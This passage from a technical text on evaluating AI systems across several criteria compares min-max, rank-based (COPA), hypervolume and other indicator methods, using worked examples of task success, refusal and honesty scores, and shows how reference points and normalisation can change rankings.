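Later studies found weaker links with capability for tests of how models behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty (whether a model states what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are correct). Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to harmful tools, found that safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability, as rated by users' votes.

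Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed how much such correlations depend on the metric and on the models. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. Among the first nine models tested, specificity's correlation with MMLU scores was 0.85.

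R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a different flaw. A model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) and the worst specificity on R-Judge (0.04). Its limited ability to carry out long tasks may partly explain its good AgentHarm score.

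Correlations from a few models are a poor basis for merging criteria or changing their weights. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. An evaluator with four systems can't usefully estimate the overlap between criteria from those systems' scores and has to rely on studies of larger groups.

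### Formulas for a common scale

After choosing the criteria, the evaluator has to make their scores comparable. Let x be a system's score on one criterion, and let m and M be the lowest and highest scores on it among the n systems compared. These are common ways to rescale x when higher is better.

| Method | Rescaled score | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − m)/(M − m) | Nothing |
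| Maximum scaling | x/M | Nothing |
| Relative difference | (x − r)/r | A reference score r |
| Fixed anchors | (x − L)/(U − L) | A low score L and a high score U, set in advance |
| Rank | Number of systems scoring below x, divided by n | Nothing |

The last formula is the empirical cumulative distribution, the share of the group that a system beats. The next table applies several of these methods to the running table, first to A, B and C alone and then with D added. Each number is the sum of a system's three rescaled scores, but the ranks in the rank row are not divided by n. D comes last in every row.

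| Method | A, B and C only | With D included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors 0 and 1 | C 2.15, A 2.10, B 2.05 | Same |
| Min-max scaling | C 1.67, A 1.50, B 1.33 | B 1.97, C 1.81, A 1.77 |
| Relative difference from A | C 0.28, B 0.16, A 0 | Same |
| Relative difference from C | A 0.04, C 0, B −0.04 | Same |
| Rank | A, B and C 3 | B and C 6, A 5 |

Under min-max scaling, adding D moves B from last place to first, even though B and C both dominate D and no score has changed. Min-max scaling divides each criterion by its range. Among A, B and C, all three ranges are 0.30, so the order is the same as for the raw scores. D's honesty score of 0.20 widens the honesty range to 0.65, so a given lead on honesty counts for less than half as much as before. This helps B because its honesty score is the lowest of the three. With D included, equal weights on the rescaled scores are equivalent to weights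 of 0.37 on task success, 0.43 on refusal and 0.20 on honesty in the original units.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two systems not depend on which other systems are compared. It also gives B's developer a reason to want a very dishonest system in the comparison. If D's other scores stay the same, B overtakes C once D's honesty score falls below about 0.37.

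The evaluator could take m and M only from systems on the Pareto front, so that dominated systems have no effect on the scale. This would remove D's influence here, but only while D is dominated. If D's refusal score were 0.81 instead of 0.60, D would be on the front, and B would again come first, with 1.93 against 1.79 for C and 1.77 for A.

Relative differences depend on the reference instead. In the table, C comes first when A is the reference, and A comes first when C is the reference. A reference score near zero is a more serious problem, because dividing by it makes every difference on that criterion very large. Javaloy and colleagues found this problem in a comparison of 14 methods for training one model on several tasks at once. The reference method had almost no error on one of the five tasks, so the average relative difference ranked all 14 methods in the same order as that task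 alone.

Scores in the same units can also need rescaling. Javaloy and colleagues re-examined a study that averaged accuracy over four test domains (kinds of data the models had not seen in training). Accuracy varied much more in some domains than in others, and the domains with more variation largely decided the average. After min-max scaling, two methods, Mixup and HGP, swapped places in the ranking.

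Fixed anchors avoid both kinds of dependence, because the evaluator sets them without looking at which systems take part. Choosing them still requires a judgement about importance. Raising the lower anchor for refusal from 0 to 0.5 halves the range and doubles the weight of refusal. B and C then tie and A drops to last, as they do when a second refusal test is listed. The advantage of fixed anchors is that the weights have a clear meaning. Equal weights mean that going from L to U on one criterion is worth as much as going from L to U on any other, and readers can judge whether they agree.

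### COPA

All of these methods except ranking treat equal differences in score as equal, which is a strong assumption for AI benchmarks. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks passed, so the size of a difference depends on which tasks the designer included. If a test contains sixty similar problems, a model that learns the one skill they require will pass all sixty at once. Ranks use only the order of the systems, so stretching the scale does not change them.

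Javaloy and colleagues built COPA on this property. They start from four requirements. The function that combines the scores should reflect the decision maker's preferences and have simple settings for exploring the Pareto front. The rescaling should work for any criterion and preserve the order of the systems.

A constructed example with two kinds of error shows why the rescaling matters. The first kind lies between 0 and 0.2 and has weight α, while the second lies between 0.5 and 3 and has weight 1 − α. The rule picks the option whose larger weighted error is smallest. With the raw errors, the first kind has no effect on the choice when α is below 0.75. With relative differences, the first kind dominates because its best value is close to zero. Min-max scaling reduces this bias but does not remove it, since the second kind has a few very large values.

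COPA replaces each score with uᵢ, the share of the compared systems that do better on criterion i. The best system has a uᵢ of 0, and a system in the middle has about 0.5. If the systems are independent draws from a larger population, uᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the share of that population that does better, with variance uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)/n. The standard error is at most about 1 percentage point for the 2,148 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it can reach 25 points for four systems.

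COPA then selects the system with the smallest value of

((w₁u₁)ᵖ + (w₂u₂)ᵖ + … + (w_d u_d)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where d is the number of criteria. The decision maker sets the weights w and the number p, which is at least 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first criterion counts the same as being in the top 75% on the second. The number p controls compensation, or how far a good position on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. When p = 1, the formula is a weighted average of ranks, which amounts to a Borda count if the weights are equal. As p grows, the worst weighted position matters more, and at p = ∞ nothing else counts.

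With positive weights and a finite p, the selected system is always on the Pareto front, but some systems on the front may never be selected, whatever the weights. With p = ∞, every system on the front can be selected under some weights, but the rule may also select a system that another system equals on some criteria and beats on the rest.

### COPA against three other methods

Javaloy and colleagues compared COPA with three other methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using average benchmark score and the CO₂ emitted by running the model as criteria. One is a plain weighted sum of the raw values. Simple additive weighting (SAW) applies maximum scaling before taking the weighted sum. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) compares every pair of models on each criterion on a scale from 1 to 9, turns these comparisons into a score for each model on each criterion, and takes a weighted sum of the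 scores. With equal weights on the two criteria, the methods selected models built on these base models.

| Method | Base model | Average score | CO₂ (kg) | Position on score | Position on CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | 3.53 | Top 0.9% | Top 87% |
| SAW | GPT-2 | 6.0 | 0.04 | Top 91% | Top 0.05% |
| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | 0.62 | Top 7% | Top 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 0.60 | Top 17% | Top 18% |

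The plain sum favours high scores because scores differ by tens of points and emissions mostly by a few kilograms. SAW uses ratios, which reverses the bias. Qwen2.5-32B has about 7 times the score of GPT-2 but 90 times the emissions, so emissions decide the result. AHP avoids both extremes, but Javaloy and colleagues object mainly that it reached only a small part of the Pareto front when they varied the weights.

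The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Javaloy and colleagues changed the scaling in SAW and AHP because the usual version had not worked well, so these are not quite the standard methods. They also judge balance by whether a model ranks similarly on both criteria, which is very close to what COPA optimises. On the original scales, AHP's choice has a 19% higher score than COPA's for about 3% more CO₂, and many buyers would accept that trade. COPA ignores it because it uses only ranks, and the small difference in CO₂ cannot offset the number of models that lie between the two on score.

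The running table shows the same loss of information in a more extreme form. Among A, B and C, each system ranks first on one criterion, second on another and third on the other. With equal weights, COPA therefore gives all three the same value, whatever p is. They would still tie if A's lead on task success were 0.01 instead of 0.20. Adding D breaks the tie. D beats A on refusal but doesn't beat B or C on any criterion, so A falls behind while B and C stay level.

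Javaloy and colleagues warn that ranks hide the size of differences and advise users to check the original scores before deciding. Ranks also depend on which systems are included. Many entries on public leaderboards are variants of the same few base models, so they are not independent, and they distort ranks in much the same way that repeated tests distort an average. For example, if developers upload dozens of variants of one cheap model, every more expensive model falls in the cost ranking.

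## Hypervolume and the choice of reference point

Ranks don't show how large a lead is, and weighted averages depend on the units of each criterion. Hypervolume has neither problem, because it uses the sizes of the scores and gives the same ranking in percentages as in fractions. But the evaluator must choose a reference point, a vector of poor scores from which the volume is measured, and this choice can change which system comes first.

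### Definition and a worked example

Let Y be a set of score vectors and r the reference point. Each score vector y in Y defines a box that runs from r to y, and the hypervolume of Y is

HV(Y; r) = volume of the union of the boxes [r₁, y₁] × [r₂, y₂] × … × [r_d, y_d] over all y in Y.

Where boxes overlap, the shared region counts once. A score vector that fails to beat r on every criterion adds nothing.

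The hypervolume can also be read as a probability. Suppose a buyer has a minimum requirement on each criterion, and every list of requirements between the reference point and a perfect score is equally likely. The hypervolume divided by the volume of that range is the probability that at least one member of Y meets all the requirements. With a reference point of (0, 0, 0), C in the running table meets 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 35.7% of such lists.

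With two criteria, we can compute hypervolume by cutting the region into vertical slices. The height of each slice depends on the best second score among the points that reach that far on the first criterion. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2018) uses the points (1, 2), (1.6, 1.4) and (2, 1) with the reference point (0.5, 0.25).

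| Range on criterion 1 | Best score on criterion 2 | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 to 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 × 1.15 | 0.690 |
| 1.6 to 2 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.300 |

The areas add up to 1.865. With three criteria, the same method cuts the region into slabs along one criterion, multiplies each slab's area by its thickness, and adds the results. For example, suppose A can run at either its lax setting (0.90, 0.50, 0.70) or the strict setting (0.75, 0.75, 0.70) from the earlier example. Both settings score 0.70 on honesty, so there is one slab with a thickness of 0.70. Its area is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.6375, so the hypervolume is 0.446. The lax setting alone has a hypervolume of 0.315.

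An extra setting can raise hypervolume but never lower it. A developer who publishes fifty settings therefore has an advantage over one who publishes a single default. A fairer comparison would give each system the same number of settings.

### Dominance, rescaling and cost

If set S is better than set T by the general test for comparing sets, S has a member that nothing in T matches or beats on every criterion. S then has a strictly larger hypervolume than T, provided that this member is better than the reference point on every criterion. Friedrich and colleagues describe hypervolume as the only common indicator with this strict property. Others, such as the R2 and epsilon indicators, guarantee only that S does not score worse than T.

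The guarantee can fail without the proviso about the reference point. For example, with a reference point of (0, 0, 0.60), B and D both have a hypervolume of zero because both score below 0.60 on honesty, even though B dominates D. Even with the proviso, a larger hypervolume for S shows only that T is not the better set in this sense. S and T may still be incomparable.

Linear changes of scale do not affect the ranking if the evaluator also rescales the reference point. For example, converting refusal rates from fractions to percentages makes every box 100 times as wide, which multiplies every volume by 100.

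A nonlinear change of scale can alter the hypervolume ranking. An evaluator might replace the refusal rate y with the number of refusals for each harmful request answered, y/(1 − y). This gives A a refusal score of 1, B a score of 4 and C a score of 2.33. The systems keep the same order on refusal, and the reference value stays at zero. But the hypervolumes become 0.63 for A, 1.54 for B and 1.19 for C, so B ranks first instead of C. Both scales describe the same behaviour, and neither is obviously right.

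The time needed to calculate hypervolume exactly rises steeply with the number of criteria. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the time for n score vectors grows like n log n with up to three criteria. For d criteria, where d is at least seven, the best bound they list grows like n^((d+2)/3), which is n³ for seven criteria and n⁵ for thirteen. Bader wrote in *Hypervolume-Based Search for Multiobjective Optimization* that the computing time had kept hypervolume from being used with more than about five criteria. Li and colleagues consider later improvements enough to make it workable for more than ten, if the sets are of reasonable size.

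The usual remedy is Monte Carlo estimation, which Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, describe as a good balance between accuracy and running time. A program draws random points from the box between the reference point and an upper corner, then counts those that at least one member of the set dominates. With 10,000 points, the standard error is at most 0.5% of the box's volume, however many criteria there are. The error can still be large relative to the hypervolume being estimated. A system that scores 0.7 on each of ten criteria fills only 2.8% of the box, so the standard error is about 6% of its hypervolume.

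### Comparing single systems

A single score vector has only one box, so no slicing or sampling is necessary. If the system is above the reference point on every criterion, its hypervolume is the product of its margins:

HV(y; r) = (y₁ − r₁)(y₂ − r₂) … (y_d − r_d)

The next table applies this to the running example with three reference points. The coordinates are in the order task success, refusal, honesty.

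| Reference point | A | B | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.066 | C |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.006 | A |
| (0, 0.45, 0) | 0.032 | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.017 | B |

The ranking changes because comparing products depends on the ratios between the systems' margins. With a reference value of 0 for task success, A's margin is 1.5 times C's (0.90 against 0.60). The product of C's margins on refusal and honesty is 1.7 times A's, so C ranks above A. With a reference value of 0.5, the margins on task success shrink to 0.40 and 0.10, so A's is 4 times C's. A overtakes C once the reference value for task success passes about 0.17, and B overtakes C once the reference value for refusal passes about 0.39.

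A small increase in score i raises the hypervolume by a proportion equal to the increase divided by the margin yᵢ − rᵢ, so the reciprocals of the margins act as weights. Scaled to sum to 1, C's weights are 0.39 on task success, 0.33 on refusal and 0.28 on honesty when the reference point is (0, 0, 0). Moving the reference point to (0.5, 0, 0) changes them to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.09. The weights also differ between systems. At (0.5, 0, 0), A's weights are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24, because its margin on task success is much larger than C's.

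The product has the same form as the one in John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, with the criteria in place of the bargaining parties. Nash argued that parties who each receive some fallback outcome if they fail to agree should choose the agreement with the largest product of gains over that fallback. He derived this from a few general conditions, including that the units in which each party measures its gains should not matter.

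The analogy suggests treating the reference point as what the buyer gets by choosing none of the systems. It does not prove that the product is the right rule here, because Nash assumed that the parties could also agree on a lottery between outcomes, while a buyer usually has to pick one system. Like the geometric mean, the product also limits how much strength on one criterion can compensate for weakness on another, because a very small margin on one criterion pulls down the whole result.

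An evaluator who is free to choose the reference point can make any system on the Pareto front rank first by placing the point just below that system's scores on every criterion. With the reference point at (0.85, 0.45, 0.65), for example, only A scores above it on all three criteria, so every other system has a hypervolume of zero.

### A reversal between two sets

The reference point can also reverse the order of sets. Li and colleagues give an example with two criteria on which lower is better. Suppose these are harmful answers and failed tasks per hundred requests. The first system has two extreme settings, (0, 5) and (5, 0). The second has four moderate settings, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). No setting dominates any other.

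If the reference point is (r, r) with r at least 5, the hypervolumes are

extreme settings: r² − 25
moderate settings: r² − 2r − 5

The moderate settings lead by 20 − 2r, so the two systems tie at r = 10. At r = 6, the moderate settings lead 19 to 11. At r = 11, the extreme settings lead 96 to 94.

The reason is the area that each system fails to cover in the square between (0, 0) and (r, r). The extreme settings miss a 5 by 5 square in the corner nearest the ideal. The moderate settings come closer to that corner, but they never reach zero on either criterion, so they miss a strip of width 1 along each edge. Moving the reference point farther away makes these strips longer, while the area that the extreme settings miss stays at 25.

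Buyers also disagree about these two systems for reasons unrelated to r. The two scores in each of the six settings sum to 5, so a buyer who uses a weighted average finds one of the extreme settings best, or is indifferent if the weights are equal. A buyer who judges each setting by its worse score prefers (2, 3) or (3, 2), where that score is 3, to the extremes, where it is 5. With r = 6, hypervolume ranks the two systems as the second buyer does, which differs from the ranking of every buyer who uses a weighted average.

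A small change in the reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume. Li and Yao compared two other sets on criteria where lower is better. The first set had the larger hypervolume (44 to 40) with a reference point of (11, 9), but the second did (49 to 48) with a reference point of (10, 11).

### Which parts of a front add the most volume

A developer who can offer only a few settings from a continuous front could choose the ones that give the largest hypervolume. Friedrich and colleagues report earlier work showing that, for two criteria, this choice depends on the slope of the front. Bader describes the resulting spread of points with a density function, which predicts where a search that maximises hypervolume will place its solutions.

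The reason is that between each pair of neighbouring points there is a small, roughly triangular region that the front dominates but the points do not. If the neighbours differ by a small amount Δ on the first criterion, and the front falls by s units on the second criterion for each unit gained on the first, the region has width Δ and height sΔ, so its area is about sΔ²/2. The total area of these triangles is smallest when the number of points per unit of the first criterion is proportional to √s.

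The number of points per unit length of the front is highest where s = 1, meaning one unit on the first criterion trades for one unit on the second. It is about 31% lower where the exchange rate is four to one in either direction. On a straight front, s is the same everywhere and the points are evenly spaced. Changing the units moves the place where s = 1, but it doesn't change which points maximise the hypervolume.

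Li and colleagues describe hypervolume as favouring knee points, where a front bends sharply and moving away gains little on one criterion but loses a lot on the other. In one of their examples, again with lower scores better, one set contains two knee points, (2, 6) and (9, 2), and the other contains three well-spread points, (1, 10), (7, 5) and (12, 1.5). With a reference point of (13, 11), the knee points have the larger hypervolume, 71 compared with 45.5. But if we move the reference point outward and give it equal coordinates, the well-spread points take the lead once both coordinates exceed about 29, because their two outer points then add long strips of area.

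The reference point therefore has its strongest effect at the ends of the front. Moving it farther away increases the hypervolume a system gains by including its most extreme settings. If the front is neither flat nor vertical at its ends, a sufficiently distant reference point guarantees that the set with the largest hypervolume includes both ends.

When both ends are included, Friedrich and colleagues can connect hypervolume to the approximation ratio, which a buyer would care about. They define a set's approximation ratio as the smallest factor δ such that, for every point on the front, some member of the set would be at least as good if all its scores were multiplied by δ. The three points in the slicing example, taken from the straight line between (1, 2) and (2, 1), have a ratio of 1.25. The worst-served buyer wants (1.25, 1.75), which is 1.25 times as good as (1, 2) on the first criterion.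 For straight fronts and fronts of the form f(x) = c/x, they prove that the set with the largest hypervolume also has the best possible approximation ratio.

This is a good argument for using hypervolume to choose settings from a known front. It is weaker support for using it to compare published systems, which seldom offer the best possible selection of settings and may have fronts of other shapes. Friedrich and colleagues also point out that an approximation ratio shows how well a set covers the front, which a volume alone does not.

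### Rules for choosing the reference point

Li and colleagues reviewed studies in software engineering and found several rules for choosing the reference point. Some studies took the worst possible value on each criterion, some took the worst value observed in any run, and one took the nadir point, the worst value of each criterion on the Pareto front. They conclude that researchers have not agreed on what to do when the decision maker's preferences are unknown.

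The nadir point itself is a poor reference point for measuring single systems. For A, B and C, the nadir is (0.60, 0.50, 0.55). Each system has the worst score on one criterion, so its margin on that criterion is zero, which makes its hypervolume zero. Researchers therefore often move the reference point slightly beyond the nadir. One method multiplies the nadir by 1.1, which makes sense only if lower scores are better. Higher scores are better in the running table, so we can apply the method to each score's shortfall from 1, which gives a reference point of (0.56, 0.45, 0.505). Another method moves the nadir outward by a tenth of the range on each criterion. Unlike multiplying, this method doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero.

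The table below shows how a new entrant, D, affects the rankings under three rules. The middle column adds D as it stands, and the last column adds a version of D with a refusal score of 0.81, which puts it on the Pareto front. D ranks last under every rule in both columns.

| Rule | A, B and C only | With D | With D's refusal at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible score | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |
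| 1.1 times the nadir shortfall | C, A, B | C, A, B | B, C, A |
| Worst observed score, moved outward by 10% of the range | C, A, B | B, C, A | B, C, A |

Under the last rule, D's low honesty score lowers the reference value for honesty from 0.52 to 0.135. B's tiny honesty margin becomes substantial, and B moves from last to first. Rules based on the nadir ignore D as long as B and C dominate it, but D can affect them once it is on the front. Among these rules, only setting the reference point at the worst possible score satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, that point can be far from the scores, which Li and colleagues warn may give too much importance to extreme settings.

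A fixed reference point close to the scores makes hypervolume sensitive to measurement error. Suppose an evaluator sets the reference value for refusal at 0.47 in advance and measures A's refusal rate as 0.50 on 200 requests. A's margin is 0.03 and the standard error is about 0.035, so an ordinary sampling error could double A's hypervolume or reduce it to zero.

When the gap between systems is larger, a reference point just beyond the nadir can leave only the best system with a hypervolume above zero, because the weaker ones fall outside the measured region. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) compared four search algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables, and this happened particularly on the largest problems.

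Tang and colleagues set the reference point by generating random solutions to each problem, keeping those that no other random solution dominated, and moving the nadir of that group outward by 10% of its range. The algorithms under comparison do not affect this point, so adding a new one cannot change how the others rank. An evaluator of AI systems could similarly set the reference point from a fixed group of older models. The ranking would still depend on which models are in the group, but no developer could change the order of the other systems by entering a new one.

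Some rules also account for the size of the sets. Li and colleagues describe one that places the reference point beyond the nadir by the range divided by a whole number h. For two criteria and n points, h is n − 1, the number of gaps between the points. If the points are evenly spaced, the reference point is one gap beyond the nadir. For a single system, h is zero and the rule is undefined.

Li and colleagues advise evaluators who want to favour extreme settings to set the reference point by moving the nadir outward by the full range. In their example comparing extreme and moderate settings, this gives a reference point of (10, 10), where the two sets have equal hypervolume. Even evaluators who know their preference may therefore need a trial calculation to find a reference point that expresses it.

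### Hypervolume in alignment and agent research

Researchers who train language models on several goals often use hypervolume to compare the resulting trade-offs. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) introduced MI-EPO, a method for training one model that takes weights for helpfulness and harmlessness in its prompt. They tested the model at eleven pairs of weights, from all the weight on one goal to all the weight on the other. Separate reward models, trained to predict human judgements, scored the answers. The average scores at each pair of weights form one operating point, and hypervolume summarises the eleven points.

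The table compares MI-EPO with MO-ODPO, the strongest of the three earlier methods by this measure.

| Task | Criteria | MO-ODPO | MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Helpful assistant | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| Helpful assistant | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 3.12 | 5.84 |

Xie and colleagues define hypervolume relative to a reference point but do not give its value. They normalise the rewards using the mean and variance of earlier data, so there is no obvious lowest score from which readers could guess the reference point. If MI-EPO's operating points dominated those of the other methods, its lead would hold for any reference point below all the scores. If the fronts cross, its lead may depend on the unreported reference point.

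The size of the lead is even harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues report an improvement of 68.8% on the safety task, although 2.70 is about 75% more than 1.54. Both percentages depend on the reference point, because moving it farther away adds volume to both methods and usually makes the relative difference smaller. Hypervolumes for two and three criteria are not comparable either, since two criteria give an area and three give a volume.

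Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, used hypervolume to study a search for better behaviour in AI agents. For each request, the search runs the agent seven times with different written policies, which are short instructions on planning, tool use and when to stop. It scores each run on task performance, the quality of the steps taken, and safety. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates and uses them as starting points for new policies. A fixed rule selects one candidate to return to the user only at the end of the search.

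On TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips under constraints, the full method reached a normalised hypervolume gain of 0.52, against 0.43 for the next best. It also improved all three criteria at once for 13.9% of requests, compared with 9.4%. Jiang and colleagues caution that several of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results suggest an advantage but do not establish one in every comparison. They also say the saved candidates are a small empirical set that does not approximate the global Pareto front. The hypervolume therefore measures the trade-offs found in seven runs, which may be far from the best the agent could achieve.

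The hypervolume of the candidates also does not directly measure the result the user receives. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the candidates that MOAE returned had an average task score of 0.844, a step-quality score of 0.974 and a safety risk of 0.208, compared with 0.817, 0.970 and 0.193 for the competing method MOCHA-Select. If safety is one minus risk and the reference point is (0, 0, 0), the hypervolume of these average scores is 0.651 for MOAE and 0.640 for MOCHA-Select. If the reference value for safety is instead the original agent's score of 0.696, and the other two stay at zero, MOCHA-Select leads by 0.088 to 0.079. Someone who cares mainly about making the original agent safer might well choose the second reference point.

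### Making the choice visible

The simplest improvement is to fix the reference point before seeing the scores and explain what it means. A company that already uses an assistant could use that assistant's scores as the reference point, so that each margin is an improvement over what it has. An evaluator writing for the public could use the level at which a system becomes useless on each criterion. Both reference points stay the same when new systems are added to the comparison. Readers may still disagree about them. A system that falls below the reference value on one criterion also gets no credit for any of the others.

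Evaluators should remove settings that nobody would choose before computing hypervolume, because these settings can still add to it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of software tests, judged by running time and by how much of the code they cover. The first set has a hypervolume of 0.77 and the second 0.43, but a team that insists on complete coverage would prefer the second, which achieves it in a running time of 450 instead of 500. For an AI system, a setting nobody would choose might be one so strict that the model refuses most ordinary requests.

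Weighted hypervolume lets the evaluator choose a weight function w that sets how much each part of the dominated region counts. Earlier research provided a basis for expressing users' preferences through hypervolume, and Bader presents methods for estimating the weighted version by random sampling. If w is positive throughout the region, a dominating set still scores strictly higher than the set it dominates, under the same conditions as before.

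The function w describes how common each list of buyers' requirements is. Several choices that looked technical are choices of w. Raising the reference value for task success from 0 to 0.5 amounts to setting w to zero wherever task success is below 0.5, which assumes that no buyer would accept less. Converting refusal rates to refusals per harmful answer is the same as weighting each refusal level y by 1/(1 − y)², which assumes that very strict requirements are much more common than lax ones. An evaluator could estimate w from data on what buyers require. Without such data, choosing w is as much a guess as choosing weights for an average.

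An evaluator who does not want to guess can report the winner for a range of reference points. These are the winners for the running table when the reference value for honesty is 0.

| Reference value for refusal | Task success 0 | Task success 0.25 | Task success 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | A | A |
| 0.25 | C | B | A |
| 0.45 | B | B | B |

A reader who considers a system useless if it fails half its tasks, but has no such limit for refusal, would choose A. In the middle cell, B beats C by only 0.136 to 0.134, so a full report would also include the margins. It would also need to vary the reference value for honesty, because raising it to 0.5 means C wins seven of the nine cells, A wins two and B wins none.

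With three reference values for each of seven criteria, a table like this would have 2,187 cells, and few readers would look through them. A count of the cells each system wins would be easier to read, but it would assume that all the chosen reference points are equally plausible.

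## Other quality indicators and what each can detect

Hypervolume needs a reference point. Most other quality indicators need a different input, such as a list of target score vectors or a range of weights, and a few need only the two sets being compared. An indicator is Pareto-compliant if it never ranks a dominated set above the set that dominates it. Hypervolume meets this condition, but some popular indicators do not.

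### The additive epsilon indicator

The additive epsilon indicator is the amount we would have to add to every score in set S for S to match set T. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, define it for scores where lower is better. With higher scores better, it is

ε(S, T) = max over t in T of [ min over s in S of [ maxᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ) ] ].

For each member of T, the formula finds the member of S whose scores need the smallest addition to match it, then takes the largest of these additions. If S and T are single systems, the result is the largest amount by which S trails T on any criterion. In the running table, B trails C only on honesty, by 0.30, so ε(B, C) = 0.30. C trails B by 0.10 on both task success and refusal. Adding 0.10 to each of C's scores closes both gaps, so ε(C, B) = 0.10.

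| System raised | To match A | To match B | To match C | To match D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

S is better than T exactly when ε(S, T) is zero or negative and ε(T, S) is positive. B and C each meet this condition against D, and no other pair does. Because ε(B, D) is −0.15, B could lose 0.15 on every criterion and still match D.

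An evaluator who ranked incomparable systems by which one needs the smaller addition would put C above B (0.10 against 0.30), B above A (0.20 against 0.30) and A above C (0.20 against 0.30). The pairwise numbers are correct, but they don't produce a ranking because the comparisons form a cycle.

A one-set version avoids circular rankings by replacing T with a fixed reference set. If the reference set is the front (A, B and C), those three systems tie at 0.30 and D gets 0.65. If it is the single perfect vector (1, 1, 1), the value is one minus the system's worst score, which ranks the systems in the cautious buyer's order: C, B, A, D.

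The indicator's main weakness is that it depends on a single gap. If B's task success and refusal fell to C's levels, C would dominate B, but ε(B, C) would still be 0.30. Only ε(C, B) would change, from 0.10 to 0, so evaluators need to report both directions. The additive version also depends on the units of each criterion. A multiplicative version, such as the approximation ratio that Friedrich and colleagues use, instead measures the factor by which scores must be multiplied. This removes the dependence on units but adds a dependence on where each scale has its zero.

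### Coverage and dominance move

S's coverage of T is the share of T's members that some member of S matches or beats on every criterion. S is better than T if it covers all of T and T does not cover all of S. Between single systems, coverage can only be 0 or 1, so it gives the same information as the dominance relation. For example, B's coverage of D is 1, and A, B and C do not cover one another. Coverage also doesn't measure how large a lead is, since B's coverage of D would still be 1 if B led by 0.001 on each criterion.

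Li and Yao proposed dominance move, the smallest total distance that the members of S must move for S to match or beat every member of T. It adds up the changes across criteria and members, so small gaps count as well as the largest one. B needs 0.30 to match C, while C needs 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 to match B. C needs 0.30 to match A, while A needs 0.35 to match C. A needs 0.30 to match B, while B needs 0.35 to match A. In each pair, the set that needs less movement ranks higher, which gives the order C, A, B.

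For two single systems, the difference between the two dominance moves always equals the difference between the systems' total scores. Ranking single systems by dominance move therefore gives the same order as ranking them by an equally weighted average, although the definition includes no weights.

### Distance to a reference set

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how far a set is from a list of target vectors, which evaluators usually spread evenly along the Pareto front. It is the average straight-line distance from each target r to the nearest member of S, so lower values are better. The corrected form, IGD+, uses the same average but counts only the criteria on which the member falls short of the target:

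IGD distance = √(Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)²)
IGD+ distance = √(Σᵢ max(rᵢ − sᵢ, 0)²)

Suppose the targets are A, B and C, and we also score system E from the earlier example, which has scores of (0.65, 0.75, 0.90).

| Indicator | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | 0.260 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.569 | 0.283 |
| IGD+ | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.147 | 0.567 | 0.107 |

E beats C on every criterion but has a worse IGD, because IGD treats exceeding a target as an error. IGD+ ranks E first. An evaluator could easily run into this problem by taking the targets from last year's systems and then measuring a better one.

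The fault can also appear when the targets lie on the true front. Tanabe and Li used 1,000 such targets, and IGD ranked one set above another that, by their account, dominated all of its points. The dominated set was spread more widely. IGD+ avoids such reversals but can give two sets the same value when one dominates the other.

### Indicators built from utility functions

R2 averages over a list W of weight vectors. For each one, it finds the member of S whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point z is smallest:

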